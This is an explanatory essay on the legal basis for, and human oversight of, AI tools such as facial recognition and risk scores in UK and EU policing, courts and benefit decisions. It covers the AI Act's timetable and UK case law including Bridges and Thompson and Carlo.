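# Human oversight of AI in policing, justice and case triage: legal basis, transparency, checking, override and challenge

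## What does AI do in public decisions, and what is human oversight?

Police forces, courts, prisons, benefit offices and immigration departments make decisions about individual people, such as whether to stop someone in the street, hold a defendant before trial, investigate a benefit claim or grant asylum. For many of these decisions, officials now receive output from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Human oversight is the set of arrangements that keep people in control of the decision. It covers who examines the output, who may depart from it and who is accountable for the result.

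An AI output is whatever an official receives from the AI system. Lawyers call it decision support when the official uses the output but makes the decision. A solely automated decision is one with no meaningful human involvement. "Meaningful human involvement" is a legal test, which requires that a person really took part in the decision and is not met by a signature alone.

Most of the systems use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data, stores them as a statistical model and applies it to new cases. In its 2026 report to the UK Parliament, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights distinguishes systems that perform one specific task from generative systems, which can produce text and other material for many purposes. The two types tend to fail in different ways. When a face-matching system fails, it identifies the wrong person,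 whereas a generative system may write a fluent page with one false detail.

### Five kinds of output

A match is a finding that two records probably belong to the same person. Live facial recognition produces matches in real time. A camera captures the faces of passers-by, and software turns each face into a string of numbers and compares it with those of people on a police watchlist. Officers receive an alert when the similarity passes a set threshold. British police are using the technology more and more, according to *New inquiry* (2026), the notice that opened the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's investigation into police technology on 25 November 2026.

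A risk score is a number or band estimating how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend or miss court. Courts in New Jersey and other parts of the United States consult the Public Safety Assessment when they decide on release before trial. It takes nine facts about the defendant, including age, pending charges and earlier failures to appear, and converts them into scores from one to six. It is debatable whether such a simple points table counts as AI, but it raises the same oversight problems as more complex tools. Prisons also profile prisoners, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence that this disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people.

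Triage means sorting cases by priority, suspicion or route before anyone decides them. It usually produces a ranking, which puts the cases in order. The Home Affairs Committee reports that police forces in the UK use AI to triage non-emergency calls.

A summary condenses existing material. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has piloted a tool that shortens asylum interview transcripts for caseworkers. A draft goes further because the official is meant to adopt the text as their own. Draft One, which the American company Axon launched in 2024, turns the audio from an officer's body-worn camera into a first version of the police report.

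These kinds overlap somewhat. A match is based on a similarity score, and a ranking is often a list of scores in order. For oversight, the important difference is what each one requires someone to do. An officer who receives a match must decide whether to approach somebody. A ranking may not prompt any such decision, because the person at the bottom of the list simply waits. Forces also use simple software robots to copy data from crime reports into police databases. Nobody acts directly on that copying, but a mistake in it can affect somebody's score.

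### One case from data to appeal

In this invented example, police charge Daniel, 24, with burglary, and he comes before a fictional court that uses a fictional risk-scoring tool similar to New Jersey's. The tool draws his record from police and court databases and finds one conviction and two missed hearings. One of the missed hearings is an error, because the court had moved the date and sent the letter to an old address. The tool counts both and scores Daniel's risk of not appearing as five out of six, which the court service has chosen to label "high".

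A pre-trial officer receives the score on the morning of the hearing and reviews it. A review is an official's examination of an AI output, before or after anyone acts on it. She would find the mistake if she compared the two missed hearings with the court's correspondence, but she has a dozen files to get through and checks only that the name and date of birth are right.

The judge reads the score with the rest of the file and hears both lawyers. This is another review, and the judge can override the score at this point. An override is an official's decision to depart from the output, such as releasing Daniel despite his score of five or detaining a defendant who scored one. The judge keeps Daniel in custody.

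Daniel's lawyer appeals, obtains the list of facts that went into the score and shows the higher court the returned letter. The appeal succeeds, and Daniel goes home after twelve days in a cell. His appeal is a challenge, meaning an attempt by the affected person to have a decision explained, reconsidered or quashed. Officials controlled review and override, but Daniel could bring a challenge himself. It depended on his knowing that there was a score and on his lawyer seeing the facts behind it.

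If the first judge's written reasons contain only a line about having considered the risk assessment, a reader cannot tell from the file whether the judge agreed with the score or merely went along with it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Agreement does not prove this bias, because a decent tool will often be right and a careful judge will then often agree with it. The number of overrides alone is therefore weak evidence about the quality of oversight.

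### Two ways of being wrong

A false positive is a case wrongly flagged, and a false negative is a case wrongly passed over. In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if released. A tool flags 250 people as high risk, including 90 of those 150. It therefore produces 160 false positives (250 minus 90) and 60 false negatives (150 minus 90). The tool sorts 780 of the 1,000 defendants correctly, but nearly two thirds of the people it flags would attend court if released.

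Both numbers depend on the threshold for "high". Raising it reduces the 160 and increases the 60; lowering it does the reverse. Technical skill can't settle whether a needless detention is worse than a missed hearing, so choosing the threshold is a policy decision, even if it is left at the supplier's default.

The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. If judges detain all 250 people, nobody finds out that 160 of them would have attended court, because people in custody cannot choose whether to attend. The 60 appear in the court's records as missed hearings, and perhaps in the newspapers. An authority that learns only from the failures it can see will therefore tend to become stricter. In triage, false positives are often the easier error to see. An investigator who opens a flagged benefit claim and finds nothing wrong has discovered one, but nobody opens the claims that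 the system passed over.

### Where the human stands

How much an official can do about such errors depends on the official's role. In what engineers call a human in the loop system, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as the bail judge does. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, software routes calls to different queues, and a control room supervisor pulls out a call that has gone to the wrong one. In the most distant role, sometimes called a human in command, a person only sets aims and reviews totals. A ministry official in this role sets the threshold for "high risk" and reads a monthly table of results, but doesn't see individual cases such as Daniel's.

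People in each position catch some errors and miss others. The judge can notice that one letter went to the wrong address, but not that the tool overrates the risk of young men in general, because that shows up only in the totals. The ministry official can find that general pattern but not the misaddressed letter. The supervisor in the control room catches whatever looks odd on the screen, as long as calls do not come in faster than anyone can read them.

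The same system may also give different people different levels of human oversight. With live facial recognition, an officer can check every alert before stopping anyone, but no officer looks again at the thousands of faces that produced no alert. For those people, the only human control is the choice of watchlist and threshold. A public body's statement that its system has a human in the loop may therefore be true only of the cases the system flags.

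### Deployers, suppliers and the public character of the decision

Two organisations are usually involved in producing an output. The deployer is the body that uses the system, here normally a public authority, and the supplier is the company that builds or sells it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text of the EU's AI Act. Under that text, a deployer is anyone "using an AI system under its authority" other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act calls the maker the "provider", meaning a body that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A police force that builds its own tool can therefore be both deployer and provider.

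More than 1,500 public contracts for AI in the UK are worth a reported £3.35 billion in total, according to *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group. Many of the products are similar to ones used in banking, insurance and recruitment, so it is fair to ask why their use by the state needs separate treatment.

A public body needs legal authority for what it does to people, whereas a company may generally do whatever the law does not forbid. An AI tool does not provide that authority, however well it works. The body must often give reasons for its decisions, and an official who cannot explain a tool's score may struggle to give honest ones. There must also be a remedy, such as an appeal to a tribunal or a court order quashing the decision. The person affected usually cannot go elsewhere. Someone turned down by one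 bank can try another, but a defendant cannot choose a different court and an asylum seeker can apply only to the Home Office. Borrowers also have little choice when lenders all buy the same credit score, although lenders, unlike the state, have no power to detain them.

AI makes it harder, in particular, for people to get reasons for decisions and remedies for harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that systems are opaque, that people often do not know AI is affecting them, and that gaps between regulators leave some of those harmed without redress.

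### The main laws

Data protection law governs the use of personal information, which nearly every one of these systems needs. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers benefit offices and most other authorities, while a separate 2016 directive covers police, prosecutors and criminal courts. Both restrict solely automated decisions. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but these were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, alongside the Data Protection Act 2018, and Parliament rewrote the UK rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

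The European Convention on Human Rights binds the UK and every EU member state. It protects the rights to liberty, a fair trial and private life, and forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of those rights. The UK's Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with these rights.

Administrative law is the general law on how public bodies use their powers. Its main instrument is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well. Under the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, British public bodies must also have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, both when they adopt a tool and when they use it.

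The UK has no general statute on AI, though the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one, and for a new regulator, in September 2026. The EU has a general statute, the AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses of AI and places duties on others that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses that matter most here, including certain systems for biometrics, public benefits, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The Act applies to a British company that sells a tool to a French police force, but not to a British force using one in the UK.

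### The AI Act's timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans, which include limits on police use of real-time facial recognition in public places, began on 2 February 2025. Most other provisions were to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU legislature adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The legislature said it was delaying provisions because technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise the rules.

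The Omnibus moves the core duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also softens a duty that already applies. Deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

The new dates apply only to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Five articles concern human oversight of public decisions, and the date each applies to Annex III systems depends on where it appears in the Act.

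| Article | Subject | Place in the Act | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Design that allows human oversight | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Duties of deployers | Chapter III, Section 3 | 2 December 2027 |
| 27 | Assessment of the impact on fundamental rights | Chapter III, Section 3 | 2 December 2027 |
| 49 | Registration in an EU database | Chapter III, Section 5 | 2 August 2026 |
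| 86 | Right to an explanation of a decision | Chapter IX, Section 4 | 2 August 2026 |

So Articles 14, 26 and 27 apply later, while Articles 49 and 86 formally apply now. The contents list beside *Article 86* in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act shows that Articles 49 and 86 are outside the postponed sections. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, also notes that the Omnibus does not change the dates of duties it does not address.

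It is much less certain whether Articles 49 and 86 have any practical effect yet. Public authorities' duty to register their use of a system (Article 49) and the right to an explanation (Article 86) both concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. Article 111(2) also exempts suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems that came into use before "the date of application of Chapter III", unless the design changes significantly from that date on. If that date is 2 December 2027, Articles 49 and 86 do not yet apply to any Annex III system now in use. Registration requires a public authority to enter a summary of its Article 27 assessment, which it does not yet have to carry out. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2027 for the Annex III rules and lists no earlier start for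 Articles 49 and 86.

However, the legislature postponed three sections by number and did not postpone the others, and a court could apply Article 86 using only the list in Annex III. Chapter III also has several dates of application, so Article 111(2) is less clear than it first seems. The safest reading is that both articles apply, but a person who relied on Article 86 in December 2026 would have real trouble showing that it covered the system in question.

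The wait may be even longer for older systems used by public authorities. Article 111(2) gives suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same date. Whether a system counts as older depends on when the first unit of its type and model reached the market. A police force could therefore buy a facial recognition product in 2028 that first went on sale in 2025 and use it for two years before Article 14 applied, as long as the supplier had not significantly changed the design.

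## What gives a public body the power to use AI in a decision?

The AI Act regulates how authorities use AI, but their power to use it has to come from national law. Parliament has written very little UK law with AI in mind, so British public bodies mostly rely on general powers that are much older than the software.

To use AI lawfully in a decision, a public body must meet four separate requirements. It needs a power to carry out the underlying activity, such as taking photographs or investigating benefit claims. It needs a basis in data protection law for using personal information. If the use interferes with a human right, there must be published rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. And whoever holds the power to decide must actually make the decision. These requirements are easy to confuse because a police force or ministry often deals with all of them in one policy document,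 but a body can lose in court for failing any one of them.

### Powers and personal data

Most public bodies have only the powers Parliament has given them, along with whatever is reasonably incidental to using those powers. A council that has the power to assess benefit claims can therefore usually buy software to help it assess them.

The police are different because many of their powers come from the common law, which judges have developed case by case. The High Court summarised the position in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). Officers owe the public a duty to prevent and detect crime, which gives them the power to obtain and store information, including photographs of people who are not suspected of anything. They may also draw up watchlists, partly under statute and partly under the common law. But they need a statute to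 use "intrusive methods" such as taking fingerprints, swabbing for DNA or entering a home. The High Court decided in 2019 that live facial recognition is not intrusive in this physical sense, and nobody has disputed this in the later cases.

Parliament has occasionally gone further and allowed a machine to decide. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions that belong to the Secretary of State, as long as an official is responsible for operating it. Few statutes contain anything similar. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, considers it an open question whether a body may lawfully use automated decision-making to carry out a particular statutory function. Mondaq's *AI and public law* reports that the Commission thinks developing a coherent framework could reasonably be described as "the most significant current challenge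 in public law".

Data protection law adds conditions but does not give a public body a power it lacks. Under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, police may turn a face into a biometric template without the person's consent only when this is strictly necessary for law enforcement, and they need a written policy explaining how they comply. A benefit office works under the UK GDPR and normally relies on its public task, which itself needs a basis in law, so it cannot use this ground to justify a fraud check it has no power to run.

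### Whose decision is it?

When Parliament gives a minister the power to make a decision, civil servants may make it in the minister's name. The Court of Appeal accepted this in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), because no minister could personally make thousands of decisions and because ministers answer to Parliament for what their officials do. The principle covers officials, and extending it to software would be a large step. Where the principle does not apply, handing a statutory power to someone else is generally unlawful delegation unless a statute allows it.

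Delegation can happen even when the right person signs the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. The same reasoning applies if a caseworker refuses every application that risk-scoring software flags, because the caseworker is signing the refusals without deciding the applications.

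Fettering of discretion, a closely related fault, occurs when a body applies a rule so rigidly that it will not consider an exception. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed the Board to refuse grants for all items costing less than £25, provided it was willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say. A council could likewise send every benefit claim with a score above 70 for closer checks, but it would be fettering its discretion if staff had no way of paying a claimant who scored 75 and produced good evidence. A council may do this unintentionally if its on-screen form has no option for departing from the recommendation.

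### The duty to find out about the tool

Even an official who keeps an open mind has to know enough to decide properly. The leading case is *Tameside* (1976). A newly elected council in Greater Manchester decided to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, and drop an approved plan to replace them. The Education Secretary doubted that the council could select the pupils before the school year began, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He ordered the council to carry out the original plan, but the House of Lords ruled against him.

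Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister had also failed to find out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers.

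In a UK Constitutional Law Association blog post of 2 December 2026, Samiul Huq applies this duty to AI. The statutory safeguards for solely automated decisions do not cover decisions in which an official takes a meaningful part, so he relies on the common law for those. He argues that when an AI output materially influences a decision, officials should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. In practice, they should know whether the output is relevant to the question the statute requires them to decide, and how often it is wrong. How much they must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system.

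Suppose a council must decide whether a homeless applicant is vulnerable, and its software predicts how many times each applicant will call an ambulance in the next year. Even an accurate prediction may be a poor guide to vulnerability, since a man with severe depression may never call an ambulance. An official who treats his low score as proof that he is not vulnerable has asked the wrong question. If the score is relevant to vulnerability but wrong for four in ten applicants, an official who does not know the error rate lacks information she needs.

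Courts have limited the *Tameside* duty. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into and how far. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, the court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough (the *Wednesbury* standard). In *Balajigari* (2019), however, the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information.

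Paul Craig, in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law*, doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is enough here. As Huq reports, Craig wants a more demanding duty of inquiry where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests as an alternative that courts review decisions more searchingly where AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is sufficient, because information about a system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision once an authority relies heavily on the system, so a court can require more inquiry without changing the test.

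The difference would probably not matter if an authority never asked for an error rate, because it ought to lose on either view. It matters more when an authority asked and accepted a weak answer, such as an accuracy figure in a supplier's brochure that came from another country's population. A reasonable authority might well have stopped there, so the decision could survive *Wednesbury* but not the closer scrutiny that Craig proposes. Huq's view that courts can tighten the duty as the stakes rise has some support. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in some immigration detention decisions than lawyers had thought.

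Huq is arguing that the duty should apply this way, not reporting a ruling, but practising lawyers already give public bodies similar advice. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils in *AI in local decision making* that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain the source, relevance or quality of a tool's key inputs. An authority also needs records of how its past cases turned out, because nobody can calculate an error rate without them. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether claimants could use *Tameside* to challenge public bodies that fail to collect such information.

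### "In accordance with the law"

The duty to inquire applies to all kinds of public decisions. A further test applies when a public body interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. Interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", and restrictions on free expression and assembly must be "prescribed by law". For police facial recognition, the two phrases mean the same test.

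The measure needs some basis in domestic law, and that law must be accessible and foreseeable. It is accessible if people can find and understand it. It is foreseeable if it gives them an adequate idea of when and on what conditions officials may act, though they are not entitled to know in advance when a camera will be outside a particular station. Lord Sumption explained in *Gallagher* (2019) that a discretion is too broad if its scope depends in practice on "the will of those who apply it, rather than on the law itself".

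A broad power can be lawful if there are limits on how officials use it, as two rulings on stop and search show. The Terrorism Act 2000 let officers search people on a hunch, without suspecting them of anything. In *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that this carried a clear risk of arbitrariness. In *Roberts* (2015), the UK Supreme Court accepted another power to search people without individual suspicion, for knives and other weapons. The police had to have evidence that the power was necessary, confine it to a defined area for a limited time and record their grounds in writing.

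The more intrusive the measure, the more precise the rules must be. The rules can be in a published policy rather than a statute, if the policy operates within a framework of law and there are effective means of enforcing it. British police forces have been able to introduce facial recognition without new legislation largely because a policy can be enough.

A measure that passes the test can still be unlawful if it is disproportionate. Courts consider this separately and later, by asking whether the benefit justifies the interference. For example, a rule that police must scan the face of everyone entering every hospital would be clear but almost certainly disproportionate.

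### Bridges: who and where

The Court of Appeal first applied the test to live facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had lost in the High Court the year before. The judges placed the technology between ordinary police photographs and intelligence notes at one extreme and the retention of fingerprints and DNA at the other. The technology was new, processed sensitive data automatically, and captured large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police.

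The force's documents did not make clear who could go on a watchlist, and they contained no criteria for where the cameras could go. Some watchlist categories were objective, such as people wanted on a warrant, but one covered any other persons "where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The Court of Appeal held that the documents left individual officers too much discretion over both decisions. It also found a breach of the public sector equality duty.

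Bridges won less than campaigners sometimes suggest. The court regarded the effect on him as negligible, since he was not on a watchlist and nobody stopped him, and it rejected his argument on proportionality. It also did not adopt the safeguards his lawyers had proposed, including a requirement that police have grounds to think a wanted person may be at the location. The judges declined to write a policy for the police or to insist on a statute, so a force could fix the defects by writing better documents.

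### Thompson and Carlo: a policy that passed

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), which covers most of London, rewrote its documents, but only after an incident near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. Its cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that works with young people affected by violence, to a picture on a watchlist. The picture was of his brother, whom a court wanted for breaching bail after he was accused of seriously injuring Mr Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. They ended the encounter after checking police records on his brother and seeing a photograph of Mr Thompson's passport on his phone.

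Mr Thompson brought a claim with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Met reviewed its policy and published a new one on 11 September 2024. It then paid Mr Thompson to settle the part of the case about the stop. The High Court's judgment of 21 April 2026 therefore covers only the new policy, not whether the stop was lawful.

The new policy allows the Met to use live facial recognition in three situations. It may look for people at crime hotspots, or at places where missing persons are likely to be. It may support security operations at critical national infrastructure or at public events where intelligence points to a threat to public safety. The Met used the technology for this purpose at Heathrow Airport and the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025. It may also deploy cameras where specific intelligence indicates that a particular person on the watchlist is likely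 to be.

To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagonal cells with 200-metre sides, each covering about ten hectares. Analysts score each cell on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes caused and the number of days on which they occurred, and they adjust the score for neighbouring cells. A cell is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command area. Officers may also use intelligence and "operational experience" to assess this. Because cells are ranked within each command area, about a quarter of them should qualify even in the safest part of London.

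The claimants said that this let the Met go almost anywhere there was a crowd. Their expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, calculated that 62% of London was open to deployment, counting only roads and paths. The Met's figure was 7.6%, but it measured usable public space as a share of the whole city, including houses and rivers, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. The judges refused to admit the expert reports because the size of the area a policy covers does not determine whether the policy is clear or arbitrary. They also accepted that the Met was choosing places by crime, not by crowds. About 97 faces a minute passed the cameras at one hotspot in Shepherd's Bush, compared with about nine a minute at another in Thornton Heath.

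Holgate and Farbey upheld the policy because its limits on purpose, people and place work together. The watchlist for a hotspot can include people suspected of the types of offence common there, which connects the person to the place. That connection is fairly loose, because the eligible offence types run from theft to terrorism, and people suspected of serious crimes or wanted by the courts can be listed wherever the cameras are. For these groups the judges relied on the policy's other limits, especially the rule that an authorising officer must refuse any disproportionate deployment. They read "operational experience" as the force's accumulated knowledge rather than one officer's hunch.

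The claimants accepted that the Met had the power to use the technology and did not argue that its use was unnecessary or disproportionate. They also made no claim under the public sector equality duty, which William Page of Birmingham Law School, writing on the media law blog Inforrm in 2026, called a missed opportunity. The judges found that the claimants' counsel had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination. There were signs that the Met had used the same watchlist, with more than 10,000 names, in different places, but the judges said that this concerned how officers applied the policy, which was not the issue before them. They also declined to speculate about permanent cameras of the kind installed in Croydon, in south London.

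So a force with a similar policy can be fairly confident its rules are clear enough, but it has no ruling that a given deployment is necessary. The Home Office says the Croydon pilot led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that the Met reported a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year. Without a comparison area, those figures cannot show how much of the fall the cameras caused.

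Mr Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is seeking donations to pay for it through *Facial recognition fight*. No hearing appears to have taken place by early December 2026, so the judgment stands for now.

### Two statutes that failed

Authorising a system by statute rather than policy does not guarantee that it will survive a legal challenge. The Dutch parliament legislated for System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined records from tax, benefit and other public bodies and used a risk model to identify people worth investigating for fraud. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation had no binding effect because it breached the right to private life.

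The Dutch judges left open whether the legislation was clear enough to be "in accordance with the law". They decided the case on the later question, finding that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The claimants in London did not raise that question. The Dutch government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so people could not check how the system had assessed them. Nor could the court check whether the system discriminated, although the authorities had used it only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. The government did not appeal.

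On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to link their databases and search them automatically for connections between people, places and events. Police in Hesse were already doing this with software from the American company Palantir. The court accepted that such analysis can be constitutional, but held that it affects people's rights in two ways. Police reuse data for a new purpose, and the analysis can generate new information about people, including some who have given the police no reason to take an interest in them.

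The two laws set almost no limits on the data or methods police could use, and they allowed analysis to prevent serious crime without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately and let Hesse keep a restricted version until the end of September 2023 at the latest. It also ruled that the legislature must set the essential limits itself but may leave details to the executive, which must publish them. English courts have not imposed a similar division between legislature and executive on police use of facial recognition.

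### What EU states cannot authorise

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices outright, so no EU member state can authorise them through national law. One is predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them or on their personality traits. The word "solely" narrows this ban considerably. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. It also would not normally cover a map that scores places rather than people, like the Met's grid. Article 5 separately bans building face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV.

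Police may use real-time facial recognition in public places only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to find suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours.

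These exceptions give police no power until their member state passes its own law, and it may choose a stricter law or none at all. The Act does not bind British police forces operating in the UK, but it is a useful comparison. The exceptions might cover the Met's searches for a particular person based on specific intelligence, if the crime were serious enough. They would not cover scanning a shopping street for anyone on a list of more than 10,000 people, some of them suspected of theft.

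### Police policy or an Act of Parliament?

After *Thompson and Carlo*, it is hard to argue that English law requires a statute for live facial recognition, and the dispute is now mainly about whether Parliament should pass one.

A public body can change a policy quickly. The Met began its review in March 2024 and had new rules in force by September, faster than most legislation passes. But the Met wrote those rules for itself and could replace them again without a vote in Parliament. Professor William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, has also seen differences in practice between the forces whose deployments he observed.

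Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) objects that facial recognition has spread across police forces without any specific legislation. The Home Office acknowledges in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) that Parliament has already set rules for police use of DNA and fingerprints. It is not obvious why faces should be different. The Joint Committee on Human Rights described the wider law on AI as "patchy and confused".

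Scotland legislated earlier, with an Act in 2020 and a statutory code of practice that its parliament approved in November 2022, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*. Scottish police had not yet used live facial recognition when the commissioner wrote, so the code had not been tested in practice on that technology.

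Those who want legislation disagree about how much it should contain. The human rights group Liberty, in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), asks for a statutory list of permitted purposes and for independent authorisation, much as in the AI Act. The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) wants a law that defines tools by what they do rather than by their technology, and that also covers councils, the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Gikay (2026) takes a middle position in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposing to put the general rules, main safeguards and oversight in an Act and leave the detail to secondary instruments, which ministers can update more easily.

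Gikay's division seems the most workable. Parliament would decide which purposes justify scanning the public, which is a political choice, but would not have to amend an Act whenever the software changed. This division is also close to what the German court required. The risk is that ministers leave the difficult choices to the code.

### The planned statute

The government has now accepted the case for a statute. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, promised specific powers and obligations for bodies that use facial recognition and similar technologies. A new independent body would take over and extend the work of the existing oversight roles. The government plans to make these changes through the Police Reform Bill, which it had not put before Parliament as of 17 November 2026. The Bill would cover law enforcement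 and some safeguarding uses in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the announcement issued the same day, describes the new watchdog's role. It would advise on standards and monitor forces. In extreme cases it could take enforcement action that might end in a court injunction against a force's use of the technology. Ministers would consult the watchdog when writing a legal code of practice, and the technology would have to be independently tested for bias by age, gender and race.

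The law would also require police use to be "intelligence led" and proportionate, so that officers use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. This resembles the safeguard that Bridges sought without success. Its effect will depend on the wording. With more than 10,000 people on a watchlist, an officer could honestly believe that at least one might pass through almost any busy street. If the Bill required grounds for expecting particular people, it would rule out many of the hotspot deployments that the High Court approved.

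In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster welcomed the plan but said it lacked detail in key areas. He asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a particular use was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. Liberty had welcomed the commitment to a dedicated law when the government announced it in the King's Speech, but argued that safeguards should have come before the cameras. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that a group of digital rights organisations sent the Home Office a list of what they considered the minimum protections in June 2026.

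The plan is about biometrics and similar technologies. As described so far, it would not settle what power a benefit office has to score claims for fraud, or what power an immigration department has to sort applications. Those bodies would still depend on their general powers and on the common law rules about delegation, fettering and inquiry.

Police use of facial recognition is expanding ahead of the Bill. In November 2026 the Met began a trial in which 100 officers can scan a person's face with a handheld device. Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised these scans as intrusive because they do not require the person's consent. The policy that the High Court upheld covers cameras that scan passers-by, so the ruling does not settle whether the rules for handheld scans are clear enough.

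## When does a human's part in the decision count in law?

A public body that has all the powers it needs may still have to establish, under data protection law, whether a person or a machine made the decision. EU and UK law provide special safeguards for solely automated decisions, including a right to human review. These safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved, however strongly the AI output influenced the result.

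Suppose two benefit offices use the same fraud-scoring tool, and it gives a high score to one claimant at each office. In Leeds, the software suspends the payment automatically. In Bristol, an official reads the file, finds the evidence evenly balanced and suspends the payment because of the score. Only the Leeds claimant gets the special safeguards, although the score determined the outcome in both cases.

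The Bristol claimant still has some protection. The office must handle her data fairly, comply with equality law and, under the *Tameside* duty, inquire into the tool's reliability. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, adds that people can object when a public body processes their data as part of its public task. The body must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Somebody has to consider those grounds, but they might look only at the general practice and not at her case.

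### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European rule is older than modern AI. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that a French statute of 1978 barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. An EU directive broadened the rule in 1995, and Article 22 of the GDPR has continued it since 2018.

Article 22 applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal effect on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect because it changes what the person is entitled to. The processing may include profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's health, reliability or behaviour.

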